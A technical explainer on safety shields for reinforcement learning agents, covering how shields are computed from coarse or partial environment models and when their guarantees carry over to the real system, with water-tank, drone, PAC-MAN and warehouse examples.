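# Safety shields built from partial knowledge and coarse models of the environment

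## How a shield is computed from a model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the resulting state of its environment, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions settles on behaviour that brings more reward. A shield restricts the agent to actions judged safe, both during learning and afterwards. Engineers compute the shield before learning starts, from a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must never happen. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique for hardware designs too complex to verify as a whole, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to learning agents.

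Building the model is the hard part, because designers rarely have an exact description of the environment. They usually compute the first shield from a seed model, which people write from what they already know, such as a pump's maximum flow or a rough map of where the cliffs are.

### Why learning by trial needs prior knowledge

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and a function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function scores each step. The agent typically starts without knowing $P$ and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

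An agent without a model of its environment learns what an action does by taking it. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a harmful state before it can label that state harmful. A large penalty for crashes does not solve this, because the agent receives the penalty only when it crashes. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) makes the stronger claim that an agent that begins with no information about the system cannot, with high probability, explore without any violation. That paper therefore gives the agent a baseline policy that already meets the safety constraint. A shield instead supplies the missing knowledge as a model.

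Violations also don't always stop once the agent has learned the task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a grid of slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### From a requirement to a safety game

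Designers usually write the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". For example, $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step, and $G\varphi$ means that it holds at every step from now on. A formula is a safety requirement if every violation occurs after finitely many steps and no later behaviour can undo it. A finite automaton can therefore track the requirement. It reads observations and actions one by one, stores only the information it needs (such as how long a valve has been open), and enters an error state as soon as the requirement is violated.

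The environment model can be just as simple. Alshiekh and colleagues use a second automaton that records which observations may follow each action, without probabilities. Such a model is an abstraction, meaning that one of its states can stand for many real ones. It must allow everything the real environment can do, or the proof of safety fails.

Synthesis then runs in four steps:

1. Pair every state of the requirement automaton with every state of the model. Each pair $g$ in this product describes both the situation of the environment and the relevant part of the history.
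2. Treat the product as a safety game between two players. The agent picks an action, and the environment answers with any outcome in $\mathrm{Post}(g,a)$, the set of pairs that the model permits next. The agent wins if the play never reaches an error state of the requirement.
3. Compute the winning region $W$, the states from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the environment does within the model.
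4. In each state of $W$, allow exactly the actions whose every permitted outcome lies in $W$.

The third step works backwards from failure. Let $U_0$ be the set of unsafe states, and repeat

$$U_{i+1} = U_i \cup \{\, g : \text{for every action } a,\ \mathrm{Post}(g,a)\cap U_i \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

until nothing new enters the set. A state in $U_i$ is one from which the environment can force a violation within $i$ steps. The winning region is whatever remains, and the shield's rule is $\{a : \mathrm{Post}(g,a)\subseteq W\}$. The computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph, according to the survey by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

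The backward pass lets a shield act in time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. A filter that checked only the next state would let the car drive on until braking no longer helped.

Safety games always have a maximally permissive strategy, which Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) define in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* as one that includes every winning strategy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates the classical result that this strategy is unique and depends only on the current state of the game. The shield can therefore guarantee safety and leave the agent every choice that is safe in the model.

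For the agent, a shield's permissiveness is the share of truly safe actions it leaves available. A shield that is maximally permissive for its model may still block many of these actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield's information justifies this blocking. For any action the shield blocks, they construct another MDP that fits both the abstraction and the history so far, in which taking the action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove. That information is not enough to distinguish this MDP from the real environment. A coarser abstraction fits more environments, and the shield has to guard against all of them.

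### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in; while it is closed, nothing does. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody has told the agent, and the agent's task is to learn an economical pattern. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear:

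$$G(\text{level}>0)\wedge G(\text{level}<100)\wedge G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{closed})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed}\wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big)$$

together with the mirror image of the last clause for opening. In whole litres, the safe levels run from 1 to 99.

With the valve open, the level changes by between 0 and +2 litres each second; with the valve closed, by between −1 and 0. Opening commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, hence to a rise of up to 6 litres. From level 93 the worst case is $93+6=99$, which is still safe, and from 94 it is 100, an overflow. Closing commits the agent to a fall of up to 3 litres, so it is safe from level 4, where $4-3=1$, and unsafe from level 3. These are the limits of the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues report. The full winning region also covers the moments when the valve is partway through its three seconds:

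| Valve | Seconds it must still hold | Levels in the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| Open | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| Open | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| Closed | 2 | 3 to 99 |
| Closed | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| Closed | 0 | 1 to 99 |

The backward computation fills in this table from the edges. It first rules out level 98 with the valve open and one second to go, because the next second can add 2 litres and the agent cannot prevent it. It then rules out level 96 with two seconds to go, because that can lead to 98 with one to go. Opening the valve at 94 can lead to 96 with two seconds to go, so the shield blocks it.

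Opening at 94 would often do no harm. If inflow and outflow are both 1 litre per second, for example, the level does not change. But the model does not rule out the bad case. Dividing the levels more coarsely than litre by litre would add more cases like this.

The product game for the tank has 602 states, counting all violations as one state and all departures from the model as another. A departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, so the proof covers only tanks whose behavior fits the model. Synthesis took less than a second. In the experiments, agents with and without the shield both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so in significantly less time.

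### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can apply the same winning region before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent the list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

The choice between pre-shielding and post-shielding depends mostly on the learning algorithm. Pre-shielding needs an algorithm that accepts a mask of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished learning, but it makes feedback harder to interpret because the environment may respond to a different action from the one the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two remedies: penalizing the rejected action or assigning it the reward received for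 the replacement. With either remedy, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path.

The usual convergence proofs still hold under either arrangement, because a fixed shield and an MDP together form another MDP. This argument no longer applies if the shield changes while the agent learns, which complicates using new data to improve the seed.

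### When some risk is unavoidable

An absolute shield blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however improbable. If a gust can always push a drone into a wall, no action may survive. Probabilistic shields tolerate a small risk, and for that they need the numbers in the MDP as well as its transition graph, the record of which moves are possible. In its basic form, such a shield computes for each action the best achievable probability of staying safe over the next $h$ steps,

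$$\sigma_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\cdot\max_{\pi}\Pr{}_{\pi}(\text{no violation from } s' \text{ within } h-1 \text{ steps}),$$

and allows the action if $\sigma_h(s,a)\geq\lambda$ for a chosen threshold $\lambda$. The maximum over policies $\pi$ means that the agent gets credit for behaving as safely as possible afterwards. If no action passes, Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least risky ones. The horizon $h$ is usually finite, because over unlimited time even a very rare accident can become certain. With $\lambda=1$ and no horizon, the rule gives back the absolute shield, and it no longer matters how large a probability is, only whether it is zero.

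Koenighofer and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery drone that the wind displaces with 5% probability, over a horizon of 20 steps. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings, which reduced its reward. Shields that allowed risks of 3% and 5% let the drone fly between the buildings, and the agents using them learned faster and collected more reward than either the agent with the zero-risk shield or the unshielded one.

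The threshold applies to each decision separately, so a shield can allow a series of actions that together violate the safety requirement. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a small MDP in which the probability of failure within four steps should stay below 0.1, and any policy that takes a risky action $B$ at most once achieves this. The shield allows $B$ at every step because the agent could still avoid $B$ from then on. An agent that takes $B$ every time therefore violates the requirement, even though the shield allowed each action.

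Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always block every unacceptable policy without also blocking some acceptable ones. Suppose an agent is sent at random to one of two rooms, with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk of death is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is not. When the agent is about to take the fatal action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second, so it must either block some acceptable policies or let an unacceptable one through.

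A shield can bound the total risk, but it must then permit fewer actions or use more memory. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step its own risk budget and shows that the overall limit holds if the budgets sum to no more than that limit and a safe fallback policy meets the limit from the start. Many shields still use the simpler rule. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores past risk to keep the computation tractable.

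### How a seed can be partial

The model used to compute a shield must cover every behaviour that bears on the requirement, but it can leave a good deal unspecified. The tank model, for example, contains no heater and no probabilities. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that traditional shielding needs a complete model of the environment for long-term guarantees, which is too strong if "complete" means exact.

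The model can leave out variables that don't affect safety, such as the air temperature and the delivery address in the drone example, since neither affects collisions. It can also merge states. In another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car drove around a block without ever crashing, though its shield received only which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels, instead of the car's exact position and heading.

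The probabilities may also be unknown. A designer can then drop them and solve the game, or keep a set of possible probabilities for each action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such sets and assumes the worst values in each.

Finally, the starting point can be a set of candidate models. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) expresses prior knowledge this way, for example as a simulator's predictions plus a bound on how far reality may differ from them. The agent's cautious fallback policy must stay within the safety budget under every model within that bound.

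## When a shield from a simplified model is safe on the real system

The safety proof for a shield carries over to the real system only if the model allows everything the real system can do. The model can also allow behaviour that the real system never shows, and the proof will still hold. Such a model is called an over-approximation.

### The exact condition

Alshiekh and colleagues state the condition for an environment that is an MDP with states $S$ and actions $A$. An observer function $f: S \to L$ turns each real state into the observation that the shield receives, such as the water level in whole litres. The model's automaton stays in a set $F_M$ of normal states as long as it reads only observations and actions that the model permits, and leaves $F_M$ otherwise. The automaton is an abstraction of the MDP if, for every sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ that the MDP can produce,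 it remains in $F_M$ while reading

$$(f(s_0),a_0),\ (f(s_1),a_1),\ (f(s_2),a_2),\ \ldots$$

Even a gust that occurs once in a million steps therefore has to be in the model.

The water tank shows why the two kinds of error differ. In its model, the inflow is at most 2 litres per second. Suppose the real pump can deliver 3. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at level 93. The valve then has to stay open for three seconds, so the level can reach $93+9=102$ and the tank can overflow. Suppose instead that the designer assumes 3 litres per second and the real maximum is 2. The shield then allows opening only up to level 90, since $90+9=99$. The agent can no longer open the valve at 91, 92 or 93, where it would have been safe, but the tank can't overflow.

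A model in which any observation can follow any action is an abstraction of every environment. But in such a model the tank could overflow in the next second from any level, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

Merging states usually adds behaviour of this kind. Suppose a real state $x_0$ leads to $x_1$, which never leads to a crash, while a different state $x_2$ does. A model that merges $x_1$ and $x_2$ contains a path from $x_0$ through the merged state to the crash. If the real system is in $x_1$, the last step of that path is a spurious transition, a move that the model allows but the system cannot make. The proof still holds, because the spurious transition only gives the environment one more option in the safety game. But it may make the shield block a harmless action in $x_0$.

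The guarantee also depends on $f$. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 50. The model allows the level to stay constant with the valve open or closed, so the stuck readings satisfy the condition. The shield then guarantees only that the reading will never show an overflow, and the real tank may still overflow. Koenighofer and colleagues similarly warn that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

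### Why the condition is enough

For Alshiekh and colleagues, a correct shield has two properties. Every sequence that the environment, the agent and the shield produce together satisfies the safety requirement, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The proof has four steps:

1. The shield's state is a pair $(q,m)$, where $q$ belongs to the requirement automaton and $m$ to the model. The shield updates both with the real observations and actions, so $m$ follows the automaton's run on what really happens.
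2. The pair starts in the winning region $W$, and the shield allows only actions that keep it there. Every state in $W$ has at least one such action, so the shield never runs out of them.
3. The game counts a departure from the model as a win for the agent. In every state of $W$, therefore, either the requirement is still intact or the model's automaton has left $F_M$.
4. If the model is an abstraction, the real system never takes the automaton out of $F_M$. The requirement is therefore intact at every step.

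Only the last step of the proof uses the condition. The proof doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it also covers an agent that acts at random or tries to cause a violation.

The first three steps hold for any model, even a wrong one, and they imply that no violation can occur before the real system first departs from the model. This may be no help in practice, because both can happen at once. With an inflow of 3 litres, the level can jump from 97 to 100 in one second, which is both an overflow and the first observation that the model rules out. After a departure, the proof no longer rules out violations.

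### Why a blocked action may still be safe

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no shield that enforces the requirement on every MDP fitting the abstraction could allow an action that theirs blocks. They construct an MDP in which the blocked action is dangerous as follows:

1. Suppose the shield blocks action $a$ after some history. By the construction of $W$, the environment can then answer $a$ with moves that the model allows and that force a violation. Since the requirement is a safety requirement, the violation comes after finitely many steps.
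2. Construct a new MDP, $\mathcal{M}'$, whose states are pairs of a model state and an observation. After each action, $\mathcal{M}'$ draws the next pair uniformly at random from all those that the model allows and from which the run can continue.
3. In $\mathcal{M}'$, every finite sequence of observations that the model allows has a probability above zero, provided the agent takes the matching actions. So $\mathcal{M}'$ fits the abstraction, and it could have produced the history so far.
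4. If the agent takes $a$ in $\mathcal{M}'$, the moves that force a violation also have a probability above zero, whatever the agent does next. A shield that allowed $a$ would therefore be unsafe in $\mathcal{M}'$.

In the tank example, the level in $\mathcal{M}'$ rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres each second while the valve is open, each with probability 1/3. If the agent opens the valve at level 94, three rises of 2 litres in a row cause an overflow, and this happens with probability $1/27$, or about 4%. Closing the valve early doesn't help, because that violates the three-second rule.

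A real tank whose pump always delivers exactly 1 litre per second fits the same abstraction, yet opening at 94 never brings its level above 97. The theorem therefore proves only that each blocked action is unsafe in some environment that fits the model, which may not be the real one.

A long record of observations doesn't change this. Suppose the valve has been open for a total of a thousand seconds and the level has never risen by 2 litres in any one second. The probability of such a record in $\mathcal{M}'$ is about $10^{-176}$, which is still above zero, and that is enough for the proof. To unblock the action based on such evidence, a designer has to accept a guarantee that holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

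### Why actions and outcomes need opposite treatment

The definition by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only the environment's behavior, because in their MDPs every action is available in every state. In many real systems some actions are sometimes unavailable, so a model can also be wrong about the agent's options. If the model includes actions the agent doesn't have, the shield can be unsafe. Suppose the model of a delivery cart includes an emergency brake that the real cart lacks. The shield will let the cart race towards a cliff, because in the model the cart can still brake.

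| | The model includes one that the real system lacks | The model omits one that the real system has |
|---|---|---|
| Action of the agent | Unsafe: the shield may rely on it as a way out | Safe, but the shield may block more |
| Outcome chosen by the environment | Safe, but the shield may block more | Unsafe: the shield makes no provision for it |

Computer scientists have long compared systems through simulation relations. In the ordinary version, which goes back to Robin Milner in 1971, one system simulates another if it can match the other's every step with the same observations. A related notion, trace containment, requires only that every complete sequence of observations from one system can also occur in the other. The condition of Alshiekh and colleagues is a form of trace containment.

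Neither notion distinguishes between the agent's choices and the environment's. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, point out that a component can therefore pass the comparison by constraining its environment, for example by refusing some of its inputs. Their remedy is alternating simulation, which reverses the direction of matching for the moves that the agent doesn't control. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) gives a compact form for control systems. Applied to a shield, a relation between real states $x$ and model states $g$ is an alternating simulation if, whenever it pairs $x$ with $g$:

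- for every action $b$ that the model offers in $g$, there is a real action $a$ in $x$ such that
- for every real outcome $x'$ of $a$, there is a model outcome $g'$ of $b$ that the relation pairs with $x'$.

Every action available in the model must have a counterpart in the real system, and every outcome that can occur in the real system must have a counterpart in the model. *A Simpler Alternative* (2022) describes this in terms of power, with the real controller at least as powerful as the model's controller and the model's environment at least as powerful as the real one.

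Alur and colleagues prove that every strategy for the model then has a counterpart in the real system, and that each run of the counterpart matches a run the original strategy allows in the model. They also show that the relation holds exactly when the agent can enforce in the real system every property that it can enforce in the model and that their temporal logic can express. If the relation fails, the agent can enforce some property in the model but not in the real system, though that property need not be the safety requirement.

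A program can check alternating simulation between two finite systems in polynomial time, but the check needs a complete description of the real system. A designer who had one wouldn't need a seed model, so in practice designers have to justify the relation from what they know, such as the rated maximum of a pump.

Alternating simulation is still slightly too weak for shields. It lets the real action $a$ differ from the model's action $b$, and the choice of $a$ may depend on the exact state $x$. But a shield receives only $f(x)$, and it checks the action the agent will actually take.

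*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) gives a small example of an alternating simulation that isn't enough when the controller can't observe the exact state. Two real states look the same to the controller. In one, action 1 moves the system on and action 0 leaves it where it is, and in the other the actions are swapped. The model merges both into one state, in which action 0 always moves the system on. This is a valid alternating simulation because a controller that knows the real state can pick the action that works, but a controller that sees only the merged state can't tell which action that is.

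The same thing could happen to a car whose model has a single state for "wall on one side". In the model, steering left from this state takes the car clear of the wall. If the real wall is on the left, the relation still holds, because it matches the model's "left" with the real action "right". But the shield lets the car steer left into the wall. The problem disappears if the observation includes which side the wall is on.

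Reissig and colleagues therefore propose a stricter relation, which they call a feedback refinement relation. Every action that the model offers in $g$ must be available under the same name in every real state that the relation pairs with $g$. When the agent takes that action, every model state that corresponds to a real outcome must be among the model's outcomes. If each real state produces exactly one observation, and the model's states are these observations, the requirement on outcomes becomes

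$$\{f(x') : x' \text{ can follow } x \text{ after action } a\} \subseteq \mathrm{Post}(f(x),a).$$

Designers can check this condition one step at a time. If it holds for every state and action, then by induction the model allows every real sequence. For example, if a noisy sensor might report the same water level as either 41 or 42, the model has to allow both readings.

Reissig and colleagues prove that their relation is necessary and sufficient for every controller designed on the model to work on the real system with only the observations as input. A particular shield may still be safe without the relation, but the designer can't infer this from its safety in the model.

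### Why averages break the guarantee

Probabilistic shields also need probabilities, and a designer who merges states has to decide which probability to use when those of the real states differ. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. On a 10-by-10 grid, the taxi already has about 8,200 states, and many of them are about equally dangerous, so merging them is tempting.

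A standard method in reinforcement learning is to average. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the transition probabilities of a merged state $g$ as a weighted sum over the real states in it,

$$\bar P(g,a,g')=\sum_{s\in g} w(s)\sum_{s'\in g'}P(s,a,s'),$$

and requires of the weights $w(s)$ only that they form a probability distribution. The aim there is behaviour that earns nearly the best reward, for which an average can be good enough.

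A shield can be unsafe on the real system if its simplified model merges states by averaging their risks. Suppose an action carries a risk of 0 in state $x_1$ and 0.2 in state $x_2$, and the shield should block any action with a risk above 0.15. With equal weights, the action has a risk of 0.1 in the merged state, so the shield allows it even in $x_2$, where the real risk is over the limit. The same happens for any weight on $x_2$ up to 0.75.

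The average gives the right long-run accident rate only if the agent is in $x_2$ half the time, and the agent's policy determines how often it is there. If there is more reward near $x_2$, the agent may learn to pass through it in every episode. If it takes the action there once per episode, the expected number of accidents over 100 episodes is 20, while the model predicts 10 and the limit corresponds to 15. Weights that were accurate when measured can therefore become wrong as the agent learns. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, in general, the transition probabilities after merging can depend on the history, so no single set of numbers reflects the original MDP.

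The designer can instead keep the whole range from 0 to 0.2. A robust shield, which evaluates each action under the worst model consistent with what is known, uses 0.2 and blocks the action. The other option is a game, described in *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (2017). The agent picks an action, an opponent picks the worst real state within the merged one, and that state's probabilities determine what happens next.

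Ranges and games are both safe, but ranges can be more cautious. In another pair of merged states, the same action has different effects. In the first state, it causes a crash with probability 0.2 and otherwise ends well. In the second, it never causes a crash directly, but half the time it leads to a skid, which ends in a crash with probability 0.1. The real crash risks are 0.2 and 0.05, so the worst the opponent in the game can choose is 0.2. Separate ranges allow a crash probability of up to 0.2, a skid probability of up to 0.5, and a probability of at least 0.5 that all goes well. The worst combination is a crash probability of 0.2 and a skid probability of 0.3, with a total risk of $0.2+0.3\times 0.1=0.23$. Neither real state behaves like this, but with a limit of 0.21 a shield based on ranges would block the action. When Schmidt and colleagues compared averages, ranges and games on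 standard benchmarks, games led to the best performance.

The game has to keep the opponent's choices separate from the agent's. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) explains that treating both as the same kind of choice gives very loose bounds. When they are separate, the game gives sound lower and upper bounds on the probabilities in the original model.

For probabilistic shields, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let a designer merge two states only if both have the same safety labels, the same available actions and, for each action, the same set of possible probabilities of moving to each merged state. With exact risks of 0 and 0.2, $x_1$ and $x_2$ fail this test. They pass if the designer assigns both the range from 0 to 0.2, and the real system is then one of the possibilities the model covers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows then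 meets the required safety probability on the original system.

The proof that a shielded agent can get almost as much reward as the best safe policy requires a further assumption, that the history of merged states and actions determines which real states the system has passed through. Without this assumption, the shield can exclude good policies. For example, an agent that can distinguish $x_1$ from $x_2$ could take the action only in $x_1$, without risk, but a shield that receives only the merged state has to block the action in both.

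## Modelling only what matters for safety

A designer can also shrink a model by leaving out variables. Omitting a variable merges all states that differ only in its value, so a careless omission can break the safety guarantee. But if the variable never influences whether the agent violates the requirement, omitting it reduces neither safety nor permissiveness. The remaining part, called the safety-relevant fragment, can be many orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. According to *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this reduction lets shielded learning scale.

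Rewards are the obvious thing to leave out of a safety model. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, give the example of a robot that crosses a room while a janitor wanders at random. The designer knows how both move, but the robot learns the cost of driving on each floor surface only by driving on it. Collisions depend only on how the robot and janitor move, so a program can work out which behaviour is safe before the robot knows any of the costs.

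### Leaving out goals and rewards

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general construction and tried it on the arcade game PAC-MAN. They start from an arena, a directed graph whose nodes are positions and whose edges are possible moves. The learner controls one agent, called the avatar, but not the others, called adversaries. In PAC-MAN, the arena is the maze, the avatar is Pac-Man and the adversaries are the ghosts.

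Each reward is tied to a token, which is either active or inactive, and the avatar earns the reward when it makes a move whose token is active. Each dot in the maze is a token that becomes inactive once Pac-Man has eaten it. A model that includes the rewards has to record which dots remain, because the same move earns 10 points only the first time.

This record makes the full model very large. Each token can be on or off independently of the others, so each one doubles the number of states, and an arena with $|E|$ edges has up to $2^{|E|}$ token configurations. For example, a small maze with 20 positions, one ghost and 30 dots has $20\times 20\times 2=800$ combinations of the player's position, the ghost's position and whose turn it is. Tracking the dots as well raises the number of states to $800\times 2^{30}$, or about 860 billion.

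The dots don't affect how Pac-Man and the ghosts move or whether a ghost catches him, so the safety model can ignore them. For the classic maze, Jansen and colleagues put the full model at about $10^{50}$ states and the safety-relevant one at about $10^{12}$. The full model is larger by a factor of $10^{38}$, which is roughly the number of combinations of 126 on/off tokens.

### From observed ghosts to a shield

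The construction then has four steps:

1. Learn how the adversaries behave by watching them in small arenas. The designer divides the positions around each adversary into zones, such as "near and north" or "far and east", and assumes that the adversary's behaviour depends only on its own position $v$ and the avatar's zone $c$. If $h(e,c)$ counts how often the adversary took edge $e$ while the avatar was in zone $c$, the estimated probability of taking $e$ from $v$ is $h(e,c)$ divided by the total count for all edges leaving $v$.
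2. Build the safety-relevant MDP, which Jansen and colleagues call a quotient. Its states contain the positions of the avatar and all adversaries and whose turn it is. The avatar's moves always succeed, and the adversaries move according to the learned probabilities.
3. For each action $a$ of the avatar, compute $\mathrm{val}(a)$, the lowest probability of a violation that the avatar can still achieve after taking $a$.
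4. Allow $a$ if $\delta\cdot\mathrm{val}(a)\leq\min_{a'}\mathrm{val}(a')$, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1.

For example, if a ghost at a junction went north 30 times and east 10 times while Pac-Man was near and to the north, the model gives these moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The designer can reuse these numbers in other mazes because they don't depend on Pac-Man's exact position. But, as in any merged model, they are averages, here over all positions in the zone. If a ghost behaves differently when Pac-Man is two steps away than when it is four steps away, and both count as "near", the shield can underestimate the danger.

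The last step makes this a relative-threshold shield, which compares each action with the safest one available. With $\delta=0.5$, an action may have up to twice the risk of the safest action. If the safest action has a risk of 4%, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 8%, and if it has a risk of 40%, the shield allows up to 80%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any. With $\delta=1$, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta=0$ it blocks nothing.

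Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would block them all. The safest action always passes the relative test. They also let the shield lower $\delta$ temporarily when the agent stops making progress. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines the two rules. Its shield uses a fixed limit and, if no action meets it, allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

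The relative rule, like a fixed limit on each decision, doesn't bound the total risk. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent can twice choose an action that adds an immediate 10% risk of failure, and then faces a final 10% risk that it can't avoid. With $\delta=0.5$ the shield allows both risky actions, because each raises the best achievable risk only from 0.1 to 0.19. An agent that takes both fails with probability $1-0.9^3=0.271$, which exceeds the example's limit of 0.2.

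Junges and colleagues had already addressed this problem by searching for sets of actions that are safe in every combination. An exact list of the combinations to forbid can grow exponentially with the number of states, so they compute one safe set, let the agent learn within it, and then look for another. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent instead chooses an action together with a safety level for each possible next state, and the shield accepts only choices consistent with the overall limit.

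### PAC-MAN and the warehouse

Even $10^{12}$ states were too many to analyse at once, so Jansen and colleagues looked only 10 steps ahead, treated each decision separately, and ignored ghosts that could not reach Pac-Man in that time. They also calculated the risk from each ghost on its own and combined these risks as if they were independent.

Treating the ghosts separately can understate the risk. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor between two ghosts. Each ghost alone seems harmless because Pac-Man can run away from it, but running from one ghost takes Pac-Man towards the other.

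The learner was a simple one that judged moves by three features, such as the distance to the nearest dot. It received 10 points per dot, lost 1 point per step, and gained or lost 500 points for clearing the maze or getting caught. The results are averages over 300 training episodes:

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
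| 9×7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but its effect on the share of games won shrank as the number of ghosts grew. Jansen and colleagues explain that, with three or four ghosts, looking 10 steps ahead isn't enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately may have contributed, since it ignores this danger. In the largest maze neither learner ever won, but the shielded one survived long enough to eat more dots.

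The second experiment left out decisions as well as variables. Forklifts in a warehouse collected packages and carried them to a shared exit, where collisions were most likely. The shield covered only the crossings nearest the exit and did not restrict the learner elsewhere. Without a shield, 16% of runs succeeded, with an average score of −186. Shielding two crossings raised these figures to 31% and −28, and shielding eight raised them to 71% and 420. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

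### An exact test for leaving something out

It is obvious that dots don't help ghosts catch Pac-Man. For less obvious cases, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, give an exact criterion. They measure safety by a cost $C(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and require the expected total cost of an episode to stay below a limit $\hat c$. A function $\phi$ assigns each real state to an abstract one. The abstraction is cost-model-irrelevant if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ with $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$ satisfy, for every action $a$ and every abstract state $g$,

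$$C(s_1,a)=C(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=g}P(s_1,a,s')=\sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=g}P(s_2,a,s').$$

Merged states must have the same safety cost and the same probability of leading to each abstract state. This condition doesn't involve rewards, so merged states can have different rewards. The test by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues in the previous section has the same form but uses sets of probabilities instead of single numbers.

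Averaging introduces no error under this condition, because all the merged states have the same values, so the weights make no difference. A policy that depends only on the abstract state therefore has the same expected cost in the abstract model as in the real system, by induction over the steps of an episode.

Comparing all pairs of states would be tedious, but a factored model offers a shortcut. Such a model describes each state by several variables and lists the parents of each variable, meaning the variables whose current values can influence its next value under some action. The designer starts with the variables that appear in the cost function, adds their parents, then the parents' parents, and so on until nothing new appears:

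$$\Delta_{i+1}=\Delta_i\cup\mathrm{Pa}(\Delta_i).$$

The resulting set contains all ancestors of the safety cost. Simão and colleagues prove that keeping only these variables meets the criterion, although a smaller model may also meet it.

Consider a delivery cart that must not hit a wall. Its model has five variables:

| Variable | Number of values | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the wall | 20 | Distance, speed |
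| Speed | 5 | Speed |
| Battery charge | 10 | Charge, speed |
| Parcel on board | 2 | Parcel, distance |
| Delivery address | 8 | Address |

The safety cost is 1 when the distance reaches zero and 0 otherwise, so the construction starts with the distance. It then adds the speed, which is a parent of the distance, and stops because the speed has no parents outside these two variables. The designer can therefore drop the charge, the parcel and the address, which reduces the model from 16,000 states to 100. Driving fast drains the battery, but the charge can still be dropped because it doesn't affect the speed in this model.

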